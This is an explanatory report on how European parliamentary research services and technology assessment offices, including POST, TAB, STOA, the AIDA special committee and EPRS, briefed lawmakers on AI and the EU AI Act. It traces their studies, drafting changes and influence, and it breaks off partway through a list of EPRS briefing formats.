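# How parliamentary research and technology assessment services outside the United States have briefed lawmakers on AI

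## What parliamentary research services and technology assessment offices do

Parliamentary research services and technology assessment (TA) offices are publicly funded bodies that explain difficult subjects to members of a parliament without taking a party's side. In a research service, parliamentary staff, often working in the parliament's library, write briefings and answer members' questions. A TA office studies the likely effects of a technology on society to help politicians decide what to do about it. Outside the United States, such bodies have written a good deal about AI since about 2020. The European Union was drafting a general law on AI for much of that time, and later debates turned to the most capable models and the large-scale harm they might do.

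Parliaments pay for this work because their members know less than the governments they oversee. A member votes on bills about medicines, power grids and software, often with only a handful of assistants, while a minister can call on a department of specialists. In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, Bennett (2026) counts correcting this imbalance among the purposes of parliamentary research, along with preserving a parliament's knowledge after elections. He heads the UK Parliament's technology assessment office, known as POST. Interest groups and the press also give members claims they cannot easily check, and Bennett cites a 2023 review of research by Ouimet and colleagues which suggests that neutral staff inside the legislature would help members check them. For AI, that may matter as much as any help against ministers, since the companies that a law would regulate hold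 much of the technical knowledge.

### Four sources of advice

Lawmakers can get advice on a technical subject from a research service, a technology assessment office, an outside author or a committee of their own colleagues. These sources differ mainly in who writes the advice and who is responsible for its conclusions.

The research service is the quickest. The House of Commons Library in London prepares briefings for debates, supports members who are examining a bill and, by Bennett's account, answers thousands of confidential questions from members each year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the European Parliament's in-house research department. Research services work to the parliamentary calendar, and a briefing is of little use after the debate, so their staff mostly collect and explain what others have already found.

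A TA office takes longer and looks further ahead. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014) describes parliamentary TA as assessment that aims to inform members of parliament, its main clients, and help them form an opinion. POST spends three to six months on a briefing. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) takes on about a dozen projects in each selection round of roughly 18 months. The extra time does not always produce a longer document. POST caps its briefings at 3,600 words, whereas TAB's early reports ran to several hundred pages. More importantly, TA offices address different questions. Library staff might explain what a bill would require of a company that sells facial recognition, while a TA office would ask what happens to public life once such cameras are common and which policies could change the outcome.

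Grunwald (2026), who heads TAB, says in *Science Advice to Parliaments* that such an office should set out several courses of action, with their costs and risks, and leave the choice to elected politicians. POST similarly gives no recommendations of its own.

In a commissioned study, a parliament pays outside authors, usually academics or consultants, to write on a subject it has chosen. Members receive the authors' own text and opinions, which can be blunt and can include detailed proposals for legislation. The European Parliament has bought such studies on AI liability and copyright. TA offices also buy outside expertise but use it differently. TAB's staff, for example, obtain expert reports from scientific institutions, evaluate them and write their own report for the Bundestag.

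Politicians carry out committee inquiries. In the UK, committees of members from several parties take evidence and publish a report with conclusions and recommendations, to which the government must respond. An EU example is the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which sat from 2020 to 2022. Even when a committee hears from excellent experts, the wording of its report reflects what the members could agree on or carry by a vote.

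Impartial analysis and political judgement are easy to confuse because committees draw on the staff's work. According to Bennett, UK committees use POST briefings to choose subjects for inquiries, define terms and support their conclusions. A statement about AI can therefore begin in an impartial briefing and end up in a committee's recommendation, where it carries a political weight that its original author did not give it.

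### The American model

The US Congress created the first TA office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) recounts that an act of 1972 established it as an agency of the legislative branch. Grunwald gives two reasons for its creation. The environmental movement had made politicians aware that new technology could have unplanned and unwelcome effects. Members of Congress also saw that the president and his departments had the money, staff and access to scientists to follow technical change, and that Congress was falling behind.

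To keep either party from capturing the office, its founders had a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats set the agenda. Outside contractors, often at universities, gathered information and did the first analyses, and OTA's own staff combined the results into an assessment that Congress could use. The process also included reviews, hearings and workshops. Ganzevles and colleagues put OTA's budget at more than 22 million dollars a year and its staff at 190, of whom about 120 were researchers. That made it ten to fifteen times the size of the average European TA office at the time they wrote, which affects what one can fairly expect from the European offices.

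The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, after Republicans had won both houses of Congress. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to save money and argued, in a passage quoted in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, that the Congressional Research Service could probably take on many of OTA's duties. The committee was treating a research service and a technology assessment office as near substitutes. OTA's staff disagreed, and in the office's *The OTA Legacy* they contrasted the research service's rapid information on legislative topics with their own deeper and more technical analysis. Later events give them some support, since in 2002 Congress began to rebuild technology assessment, this time inside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

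### How European parliaments adapted it

European politicians followed OTA closely, but most were slow to set up similar offices. Members of the German Bundestag debated a German version as early as 1973 but did not get one until 1990. In France, the push for an office came from debates in the early 1980s on nuclear, space and cable programmes. According to the French office's own account, quoted by Grunwald, the French parliament concluded that it could not evaluate the government's decisions on the main directions of science and technology policy, so it set up its own assessment body. Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also founded offices in the 1980s. The European Parliament launched its programme for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) in 1987, two years after adopting a report that called for such an office.

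Germany had to adapt the American design. Congress is separate from the president, so an office that serves Congress automatically serves a counterweight to the executive. In Germany, the governing parties hold the majority in parliament and its committees, so an office that took orders from the majority would do little to strengthen scrutiny of the government. The Bundestag therefore requires consensus among the parties when its research committee chooses TAB's subjects.

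EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish three arrangements that have grown up in Europe. (EPTA is the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links the offices.)

In the first arrangement, members of parliament do the assessment themselves through a permanent parliamentary body. France is the standard example. National Assembly deputies and senators make up and lead its parliamentary office for the evaluation of scientific and technological choices (OPECST).

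Elsewhere, parliamentary staff do the research. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is part of the House of Commons research and information team and serves both houses. It has 13 permanent staff, and a board of outside scientists and members of both houses advises it on what to study.

The German Bundestag hires an outside institute to run its technology assessment office, TAB. The Bundestag invites bids every five years, and since 1990 the contract has gone to an institute that is now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, often with partners. The contract requires the institute to give independent and neutral advice. It also frees the head of TAB from instructions by the university's management, so that the university cannot use the office to lobby for itself.

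The heads of two of these offices see different advantages in how their offices are set up. Grunwald credits the outside contract with securing TAB's scientific independence, and notes that the office has survived several changes of majority in 35 years. Bennett sees an advantage in being inside parliament. He argues that members can trust parliamentary officials to work for their benefit, and cites research in which knowing and trusting a source made lawmakers more willing to use its evidence. Both claims are plausible, but each man is defending the design of the office he runs.

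An office's legal arrangement is also a less reliable guide to how it works than it seems. Ganzevles and colleagues found that earlier scholars had sorted TA offices mainly by their distance from parliament and concluded that the more distant ones tend to involve more citizens and interest groups and to use a wider range of methods. They thought this approach was too narrow, because a government may be a client alongside the parliament, and scientists or interest groups may sit on the board, help set the programme, pay for the work or evaluate it. Two institutes outside parliament can thus differ greatly in whom they serve. The Dutch Rathenau Institute, which belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences, has a looser connection to politics than TAB does.

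EPTA has linked these offices since 1990. It is a light structure with a council, a yearly conference and a presidency that passes to another member each year. A full member must operate in Europe, serve a parliament, work on technology assessment or something close to it, have competence in scientific and technical questions and have its own budget and secretariat. Bodies that meet only some of these conditions can join as associates, without a vote. The list in EPTA's *Full Members* has 14 entries:

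- Austria, Catalonia, the European Parliament, Finland, France, Germany and Greece
- Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

EPTA's *Associates* lists ten more, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Chile. That makes 24, one more than the 23 members given on EPTA's home page. Membership changes over time, and the Flemish Parliament, for instance, decided in 2011 to close its TA institute. Members also vary in form. Finland's is a committee of 17 members of parliament who meet twice a week to discuss long-term questions. Three or more members can start a joint project, and 19 members and associates contributed to a report on AI and democracy in 2024.

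### The AI Act in outline

Much of what the European services wrote about AI concerned one law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each had to adopt a position and negotiate a common text. *Artificial intelligence act*, a page by Maria Niestadt of the Parliament's research service, describes how they did so. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's discussions as rapporteurs, the members who draft a committee's position on a bill. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, the Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its provisions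 apply in stages.

The act sorts AI systems into risk classes, mainly by what people use them for. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour. High-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, education or law enforcement, must meet requirements on matters such as testing and training data. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, so that people know when they are looking at a deepfake. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, remain largely free of new rules.

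A general-purpose AI model fits badly into this scheme because it can perform many tasks and other companies can build it into many products, so its maker cannot judge the risk from a single use. The Commission's 2021 proposal was based on the risk classes. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, the Parliament proposed layered rules in 2023, and the final act sets separate duties for the makers of such models. A briefing from 2021 therefore covers a substantially different bill from the one lawmakers approved in 2024.

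The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The definition in Article 3 covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on a model. Makers of models with systemic risk face stricter requirements. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission (2025) notes that it can change this threshold. The legal term overlaps with what the following sections call severe risks, meaning harms such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Systemic risk is broader because it also includes damage to fundamental rights.

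The EU's first substantive amendment to the act, a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was proposed by the Commission in November 2025 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

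## The European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA)

At the European Parliament, politicians choose the subjects for technology assessment, officials manage the work and outside experts write most of it. The politicians sit on the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, which still goes by STOA, the initials of its original name. The Parliament publishes the panel's studies, but they express their authors' views, so claims about STOA's position on AI usually need checking.

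### How a proposal becomes a study

The panel has 27 members. According to STOA's *History and mission*, eleven permanent committees nominate them for renewable terms of two and a half years. The eleven include the internal market and civil liberties committees, which led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. The vice-president of the Parliament responsible for STOA also belongs to the panel and forms its bureau with a chair and two vice-chairs, whom the panel elects. *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024) reports that the panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right group, as chair in October 2024. Any member of the Parliament may attend its meetings, but only panel members vote.

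A study starts with a proposal, which any member or parliamentary body can submit. The bureau usually makes a recommendation, as EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* explains, and the panel then decides. STOA's *Projects* gives the four criteria:

- how relevant the subject is to the Parliament's work
- its scientific and technological interest
- its strategic importance and its fit with the panel's priorities
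- what scientific evidence already exists on it

The panel can accept a proposal, change it, merge it with another or reject it, and can do so with only some of its members present. Ten of the 27 members attended the January 2024 meeting at which the panel approved one member's proposal for a foresight study on EU research funding, according to the minutes from STOA (2024).

STOA runs two types of project. A technology assessment examines a technology that experts already understand fairly well, and it produces policy options. A scientific foresight project looks 20 to 50 years ahead at uncertain developments and deliberately includes unlikely effects. Severe risks from AI would fit the foresight format well, but a member or committee would first have to propose the subject.

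After the vote, the work passes to the Scientific Foresight Unit, the part of EPRS that includes STOA's secretariat. The unit mostly hires outside universities, research institutes, laboratories, consultancies or individual researchers to do it. *EU civic engagement* (Bådum, Ladegaard and colleagues, 2026) had ten authors from three organisations, with one official of the unit in charge. According to its disclaimer, the study is background material for members and staff to use in their work, its content is "the sole responsibility of its author(s)", and any opinions in it should not be taken as the Parliament's official position.

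A dispute in 2023 showed how politics can affect a study between draft and publication. According to Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023), STOA published a study on pharmaceutical innovation online on 27 October and took it down three days later. Ehler and another panel member from his group, Pernille Weiss, had sent the authors questions, mostly about their methods and evidence. Weiss was also a rapporteur on the EU's pharmaceutical reform, and her draft report was closer to the industry's position than the study was. The industry's European federation had also sent comments, which the secretariat forwarded to the authors.

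The secretariat said a clerical error had caused the early publication, and the study returned on 23 November with a section of questions and answers. STOA's rules let the panel hold back a study for review by independent scientists, but several members objected that nobody had requested such a review. The case shows that members could delay a study they disliked, but it does not show that they changed its findings. In January 2024 the panel endorsed guidelines for conducting and publishing studies.

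### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

STOA ran a Centre for Artificial Intelligence during the 2019 to 2024 term. According to Boucher (2020), *STOA establishes a centre of dialogue and expertise on AI*, the panel decided to create it on 19 December 2019 and launched it with a workshop on 29 January 2020. The centre produced studies, organised public events and offered expertise on what AI can and cannot do and on its ethical, legal, economic and social effects. It had no independent mandate and worked within STOA, following the panel's decisions.

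An international advisory board was to help STOA plan its work, with an emphasis on AI. Twenty-one people from universities, international organisations, companies and think tanks had agreed to join by November 2020. STOA and EPRS also partnered with the parliamentary network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The launch workshop produced little that a legislator could use. According to *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (Kritikos, 2020), its main conclusion was that Europe needed a balanced and inclusive governance framework if it wanted to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

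The centre left a catalogue of the Parliament's research on AI, whose newest entries suggest what interested members at the time. In the January 2021 edition, STOA's *AI Repository* (2021), these include a short paper on AI in road traffic. A year later, STOA's *AI Repository* (2022) lists a study on biometric identification and human rights near the top, and another on the technologies Europe needs to depend less on others. Filote and Furman's review of the term's achievements does not mention the centre.

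### The studies of 2020 to 2022

The broadest of the early studies is STOA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020). Philip Boucher, an official in STOA's unit, wrote it as an accessible introduction for members. It came out shortly after the Commission closed the consultation on its AI white paper and the Parliament voted to set up the AIDA committee, as Boucher notes in *New STOA study on artificial intelligence* (2020). The study explains systems that follow rules written by experts and systems that learn patterns from data, then sets out regulatory, technical and social measures.

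Boucher also touched on severe risks. He treated AI with general, human-like abilities as speculation because it would need a fundamental breakthrough. He mentioned the possibility that AI might escape human control, but grouped it with questions about developments that might never happen. A member who read the study in 2020 would have learned that the concern existed, and probably concluded that it did not call for legislation yet.

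Three other studies covered narrower subjects. In March 2020, Eleanor Bird, Alan Winfield and colleagues at the University of the West of England examined the moral questions AI raises and how well existing guidelines deal with them. They compared ethical frameworks and national strategies from many countries, and found gaps on the fair sharing of benefits, responsibility for harm, the exploitation of workers and AI's energy use.

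Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, wrote the June 2020 study on AI and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. He used legal analysis to assess whether AI systems that learn from large amounts of data can comply with the regulation's principles, such as the rule that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. He concluded that they can, and that the GDPR needed no major change. But he found many of its provisions too vague for companies to know what to do, and wanted data protection authorities to give more guidance.

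The June 2022 healthcare study, by Karim Lekadir of the University of Barcelona and colleagues, reviewed medical uses of AI and identified seven kinds of risk, including harm to patients from errors, bias against some groups, poor transparency and gaps in accountability. One of its policy options was an "AI passport", a standard record of how developers had built and tested a medical AI tool and how it performed in use. Others included training for health workers and help for European countries that lag behind in medical AI. These practical proposals address harm to individual patients rather than large-scale harm.

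### Did STOA's work feed the AI Act?

STOA claims some credit for the AI Act. The European Science-Media Hub, STOA's platform for contact between scientists, politicians and the press, writes in *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence in the European Parliament’s legislative term* that STOA's work contributed to the Parliament's discussions as it prepared the act. Filote and Furman go further, writing that the panel "played a crucial role in shaping" EU regulation of AI.

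Neither text names a study, an article of the act or a member who used STOA's work. Both come from the Parliament's own services, and the hub's text accompanies a video looking back on the term. In January 2024 the panel had asked its staff to make videos about the term's highlights, so a favourable account is likely. STOA's *AI-related activities*, by comparison, cites the AIDA committee as its example of the Parliament's leading role in regulating AI.

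Sartor's study is a reasonable test of the claim because it appeared ten months before the Commission proposed the act. Sartor called for a broad public debate about which uses of AI the law should forbid and which it should allow only under certain conditions and controls. The act follows this pattern by banning some uses and classing others as high-risk. It also leaves the GDPR in force, consistent with Sartor's view that the regulation needed no major change.

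The match is only partial. Sartor was concerned with AI that processes personal data, whereas the act also covers systems that process none, such as those that control critical infrastructure. His options also include no equivalent of the act's later rules for general-purpose models.

Even the points that match are weak evidence of influence. The Commission's white paper of February 2020 had already proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, so Sartor and the act's drafters could have drawn on the same debate. The comparison does show that members had access to the idea in a study from their own institution before the bill arrived. Showing that they used it would take more direct evidence, such as an amendment that cites the study or a rapporteur's account of relying on it. A poor match would not prove that a study was useless either, because the study may have helped members understand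 a bill or persuaded them to drop a bad idea.

### Generative AI since 2024

By the end of the 2019 to 2024 term, the Science-Media Hub described STOA as monitoring generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI was one of the panel's many subjects. ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025) counts 13 studies and one briefing that year, and mentions topics ranging from textiles and alternative proteins to mental privacy and fishing technology.

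STOA held a workshop on generative AI in science on 29 April 2025. The European Science-Media Hub's *Generative AI in science* (2025) introduced the topic with a 2024 scientific article that began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The journal has since retracted the article because the authors had not disclosed their use of AI.

*Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025) summarises the discussion. Speakers from the Commission mostly described its efforts to promote AI in research, while several academics worried about research integrity and about how scientists exchange knowledge. Sebastián Ventura Soto of the University of Córdoba replied that new AI tools could also help with these problems. Lina Gálvez, a vice-chair of STOA, closed by announcing a study on open science and generative AI. She said that since the Commission was already promoting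 generative AI, STOA would look at the technology's effects on scientific exchange.

Julia Priess-Buchheit of Kiel University coordinated that study, and STOA scheduled its presentation to the panel for 9 July 2026, about 14 months after the workshop. According to the team's protocol, *Open Science and the Effects of Generative AI in Scientific Exchange*, the researchers planned to review EU policies and transcripts of STOA workshops, spend a day building scenarios with five to eight stakeholders, and then compile a list of risks and policy options. With so few participants, the scenarios can suggest possibilities but give little indication of how likely they are, and the team describes the study as exploratory.

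In the European Science-Media Hub's *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026), Priess-Buchheit says that generative AI can help researchers with translation and with navigating large amounts of information, but can also produce convincing errors and hide where a claim came from. Of the study's five priority risks, she thinks unequal access matters most. If AI skills and reliable infrastructure stay in a few places, scientific exchange will become faster but less equal. Her main safeguard is transparency about the data, methods and tools behind a result.

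In a May 2026 study, Bådum and colleagues examined how digital tools and AI could help citizens take part in EU policymaking. They reviewed the literature, mapped 94 tools from around the world, studied 11 cases in depth and tested their findings in a foresight exercise with experts. They used AI models for a first analysis of the tools and then checked the results.

The study concludes that AI has not yet been shown to greatly improve citizen participation. Most applications work in the background, grouping comments by theme, summarising them or translating them. How institutions respond matters more than the software, because participants become frustrated and lose confidence in the process when officials do not explain what they did with citizens' contributions. The study's ten policy options therefore begin with how much influence citizens should have, and the use of AI is ninth.

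STOA discussed these questions at a workshop on 9 June 2026. In *Digital technology and artificial intelligence as a means of bringing institutions*, Schröter (2026) quotes Benifei, the AI Act rapporteur, who wanted AI to help citizens understand how the EU makes decisions and institutions understand citizens. Bjørn Bedsted, a co-author of the study, answered in effect that institutional conditions matter far more than tools. Peter Mechels, who leads a project on online platforms, warned that without a political commitment to act on what citizens say, even the best tool would produce "another form of democratic theatre".

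Bådum and colleagues warn of bias, invented facts, misrepresentation of what citizens said, and errors that spread from one step of an analysis to the next. Like the risks that Priess-Buchheit describes, these are problems of reliable information and fair access, and they do not include severe risks.

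## The European Parliament's special committee on AI, 2020 to 2022

While STOA was commissioning its studies, the European Parliament also set up a special committee of 33 members, known as AIDA, to study AI. Special committees are temporary and cover a single subject. They can make recommendations but cannot amend bills, which is the work of the permanent committees. AIDA first met in September 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act seven months later, so for most of AIDA's existence other committees had a bill to deal with on the subject it was studying.

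### An economic mandate

Klaus Welle, then the Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, a former president, championed a plan for three special committees, one of them on AI, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs are struggling to agree on creation of special committees*. The political groups took until June 2020 to settle the details. The liberal Renew group had hoped the AI committee would also cover digital business, but according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*, the final deal left this out.

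The Parliament created the committee on 17 June by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) required members to analyse AI's future effects on the EU economy, in fields from skills and health to defence and energy. EU Monitor's *Special committee on artificial intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA)* lists two other tasks, studying how other countries handle AI and working out common European goals. The mandate's emphasis on growth and competitiveness explains much of the committee's later report.

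The committee's members elected Dragoș Tudorache as chair by acclamation at their first meeting, on 23 September 2020. Its initial term was 12 months (Agence Europe, *Dragoș Tudorache elected chairman of European Parliament special committee on artificial intelligence*, 2020), but it continued until May 2022. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group, became rapporteur and wrote the draft report.

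### Hearings, working papers and studies

The committee held public hearings on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy and security, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market, and issued a working paper on each between February and June 2021. These six subjects became the case studies in its report.

Members also had research from the Parliament's own services. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022) lists 26 of their studies, 15 from EPRS and 11 from the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, the department that supports the committees. Ten of those 11 appeared while AIDA was sitting, on subjects such as open-source AI, smart cities and the financial sector. The EPRS list includes three of the STOA studies described above, by Boucher on how AI works, Bird and colleagues on ethics, and Sartor on data protection.

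Committees often list studies as a formality, so footnotes are better evidence that anyone used the work. In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), Voss cited the ethics study for the claims that AI's impact on warfare could rival that of nuclear weapons and that excessive trust in automation had been a major factor in several aircraft crashes. He cited a 2020 study by the committees' department for the more optimistic claims that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030 and raise labour productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035.

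Only the emissions estimate remains in the adopted report. The productivity estimate later reappeared in an EPP Group brochure, this time as a forecast for European productivity. So research from the Parliament's services did reach the rapporteur, but the politicians decided which parts to keep.

### What the committee reported

Each case study sets out opportunities, risks and obstacles. Some of the main findings were:

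- **Health:** AI can speed up diagnosis and drug development, but a faulty or biased system could direct care to the wrong patients, so professionals must keep oversight.
- **Climate:** AI can help to cut emissions, although data traffic and digital infrastructure already use about 7% of the world's electricity.
- **Security:** poorly supervised AI in command centres or missile sites could escalate a conflict automatically.
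- **Competitiveness:** the companies that already hold the most data will probably dominate AI too, and pricing algorithms could collude in ways that authorities cannot prove.
- **Labour market:** AI was replacing or assisting people in some tasks, with no detectable effect yet on the labour market as a whole.
- **Democracy:** machine learning makes it easier to manipulate voters with personalised messages, while lawmakers struggle to understand new applications well enough to regulate them.

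The committee concluded from the six cases that the risk usually comes from what people use AI for and rarely from the technology itself. This was consistent with the risk classes in the Commission's bill.

The members were gloomy about Europe's position. By their figures, the United States and China accounted for more than 80% of the 25 billion euros invested each year in the shares of AI and blockchain companies, and the EU for 7%. Only 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2020. A quarter of people in the EU could connect to a 5G network, compared with 76% in the United States. The committee judged that the United States led overall and that China was catching up quickly. It considered the EU ahead in regulation and strong in industrial software and robotics.

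Some of these comparisons are rough. The report puts annual public investment in AI at 1 billion euros for the EU and 5.1 billion for the United States, using European data from 2018. The same paragraph gives EU investment in 2019 as 7.9 to 9 billion euros, without explaining whether this includes private money. A member could fairly conclude that Europe was behind, but would have struggled to work out by how much.

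The roadmap is the longest part of the report. According to the Parliament's summary of the resolution, published as *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), it runs to 2030, by which time members wanted 75% of European businesses to use cloud services, big data and AI, every urban area to have 5G, and the EU's digital infrastructure to be climate neutral. They also asked for more research money, AI training for citizens and better access to data. They acknowledged that the EU lacked the legal power to carry out the whole plan and recommended further talks with the member states.

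The committee wanted strict legal safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Low-risk uses might need transparency rules, for example so that consumers know they are dealing with a machine. Regulators should judge whether a system is high-risk by its actual use and context, and by how likely, severe and irreversible the possible harm is. Developers of high-risk systems should keep logs of what the systems do and, where relevant, build in a "stop button".

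The members worried more about mass surveillance than about any other political use of AI. They rejected any scoring of citizens by public authorities and asked the Commission and governments not to fund systems for mass surveillance or social scoring. They also condemned European companies that sell authoritarian regimes biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. They did not call for a ban on facial recognition, and wrote only that using AI to acquire biometric data could be either harmful or beneficial.

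The report has one sceptical paragraph on general AI and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or outperform people across many fields. The committee called these systems hypothetical and noted doubts about whether anyone could ever build them. It urged lawmakers to deal with harms that AI was already causing, such as racial and sex discrimination. Among the other severe risks, the committee took military escalation and AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously but did not discuss AI help with biological or chemical weapons.

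### From Voss's draft to the adopted text

Voss's draft of 2 November 2021 was much more combative than the adopted version. He described the global technology race as a "fight for survival" and warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states. In the adopted version, the danger is that Europe will have to follow rules and standards set by others. Members also corrected the figure for AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 from 11 billion euros to 11 trillion.

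Voss explained in the draft that a character limit had forced him to leave out many recommendations, and that he would restore them as amendments in December. The text's growth from 165 paragraphs to 304 is therefore not a measure of opposition to him. Changes to passages he had already written are better evidence about the negotiations.

Voss wanted law enforcement agencies to make full use of AI, including real-time facial recognition in select locations, and argued that well-designed algorithms could be more neutral than human officers. The committee deleted both points. It kept a sentence on AI's value in fighting crime, added a warning about discrimination, and called for human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions.

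In the draft, Voss called the vast majority of AI systems "almost or even completely risk-free" and wanted companies to regulate low-risk systems themselves. The report that members adopted describes most systems as low-risk, drops self-regulation and allows for transparency rules. This brought the committee closer to the Commission's bill, which already included transparency duties for some systems outside the high-risk class.

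The editing also weakened a reference to a severe risk from superhuman AI. Voss had mentioned machines that might "break free from human control", though only to doubt that they were possible. The adopted text says that general AI might outperform human intelligence in many areas but leaves out the idea of losing control, so that paragraph does not explain why some people feared such systems.

Voss wanted to exempt purely military uses of AI from civilian AI law and suggested that the EU consider AI-powered "counter-strikes" against repeat cyberattackers. The committee kept the separation between military and civilian uses, but added strict human control and a call for a binding international ban on fully autonomous weapons. It still accepted that cyber defence works better with some offensive means, provided their use complies with international law.

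The best evidence of outside interest in a change to the draft concerns AI in the workplace. In the draft, Voss was "concerned" about the use of AI to monitor employees. The committee condemned the practice, said it should not be allowed and asked for a law on AI at work. UNI Europa (2022), a European trade union federation, welcomed these passages the day after the committee vote. It gave special mention to the members who had raised the treatment of workers, without naming them, and did not claim to have written the wording.

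On 22 March 2022 the committee adopted the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. All the EPP, social democratic, liberal and Green members who took part voted for it, as did two members without a group. The two members of the Left group voted against, and the six members from the two groups to the right of the EPP abstained. This result is consistent with the changes on policing, work and weapons, which would all have made the text easier for social democrats and Greens to support, but the roll call does not record who proposed those changes.

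The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resolution was not binding, and AIDA's work ended with it.

### AIDA and the AI Act

The clearest link between the committee and the AI Act is that two AIDA members became the Parliament's lead rapporteurs on the act: Tudorache, who chaired the committee, and Brando Benifei, who voted for its report. Before negotiating the details of the bill, both had access to the hearings and papers of a committee devoted entirely to AI, more preparation than most members of any parliament get for a technical law.

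The main argument that AIDA built shared knowledge is that it gave the same evidence and vocabulary to members from groups that disagree about policing, business and the role of the state. They could argue about facial recognition or self-regulation in a text with no legal force, and so learn which positions had majority support. This plausibly helped when the real negotiations began. The effect is hard to prove, though, because an interest in AI may have led Tudorache and Benifei both to join the committee and to become rapporteurs.

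The EPP Group claims much more. In its brochure, produced after the launch of ChatGPT, Voss and his colleague Eva Maydell write that AIDA "laid the foundations" of crucial safeguards and that its roadmap strongly shaped the Parliament's positions on AI. They also say that their group's approach greatly influenced the act. The group is praising its own members here, and the examples it gives are uneven.

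Regulatory sandboxes, where developers test AI under the supervision of authorities, are a weak example. AIDA supported them, but the Commission had already included them in its April 2021 proposal. Risk-based regulation is also a weak example, because the committee explicitly endorsed the Commission's 2020 white paper on this point.

The definition of AI is a better example, because the law moved in the direction AIDA had recommended. Voss and then the committee wanted lawmakers to draw on the OECD's definition. The Commission's proposal relied on a list of programming techniques, but the final act uses wording close to the OECD's. Governments and companies also had good reasons to want a definition that other countries shared, so the committee was at most one influence among several.

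The timing is a reason to doubt any larger claim about AIDA's influence. When AIDA adopted its report, the Commission's bill was 11 months old and already contained the important choices about its structure. Other committees had the power to amend it. Voss seems to have seen this as a limitation, since his draft called for a digital committee with legislative powers. Members dropped that request from the final version and asked the existing committees to follow up on the roadmap.

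The members wrote in their report that AI could solve only clearly defined tasks in narrow fields, such as chess or image recognition. This was already doubtful in March 2022, because OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could translate, summarise and write computer code without separate training for each task. Such abilities became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the plenary vote.

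AIDA's report contains no rules for the makers of general-purpose models. It ties risk to a system's concrete use, which suits such models as badly as the Commission's risk classes did. The report therefore does not support the claim by Manfred Weber, the EPP group's chair, in his foreword to the EPP brochure that AIDA's members made sure there would be guardrails for powerful systems such as ChatGPT. When the Parliament wrote rules for the makers of these models in 2023, its members had to look elsewhere for advice.

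## European Parliamentary Research Service briefings on the AI Act

Members of the European Parliament who had to vote in 2023 on rules for models such as ChatGPT could turn to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. EPRS had followed the AI Act since the Commission proposed it. One of its researchers, Tambiama Madiega, published four editions of a briefing on the Act between November 2021 and September 2024. Comparing the editions shows what an ordinary member could have learned from EPRS about general-purpose AI, and how long before or after the votes.

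### The department and what it publishes

EPRS is one of the directorates-general that make up the Parliament's administration. It works for all members, whereas the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, which supplied many of AIDA's studies, supports the committees. Within EPRS, the Members' Research Service writes the briefings on bills, while other units examine the Commission's impact assessments and manage STOA's studies. Each briefing's author is solely responsible for its content, as with STOA's studies.

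The department's work on the AI Act came mainly in four formats:

- An "EU Legislation in Progress" briefing follows one bill from proposal to adoption. Each of Madiega's editions has 12 or 13 pages on the bill, the opinions of interest groups and academics, and the progress of negotiations. EPRS updates these briefings at key stages.
- An "At a glance" note has one or two pages. It introduces a subject or prepares members for a plenary vote.
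- An in-depth analysis is longer and examines one subject, such as facial recognition, from several angles.
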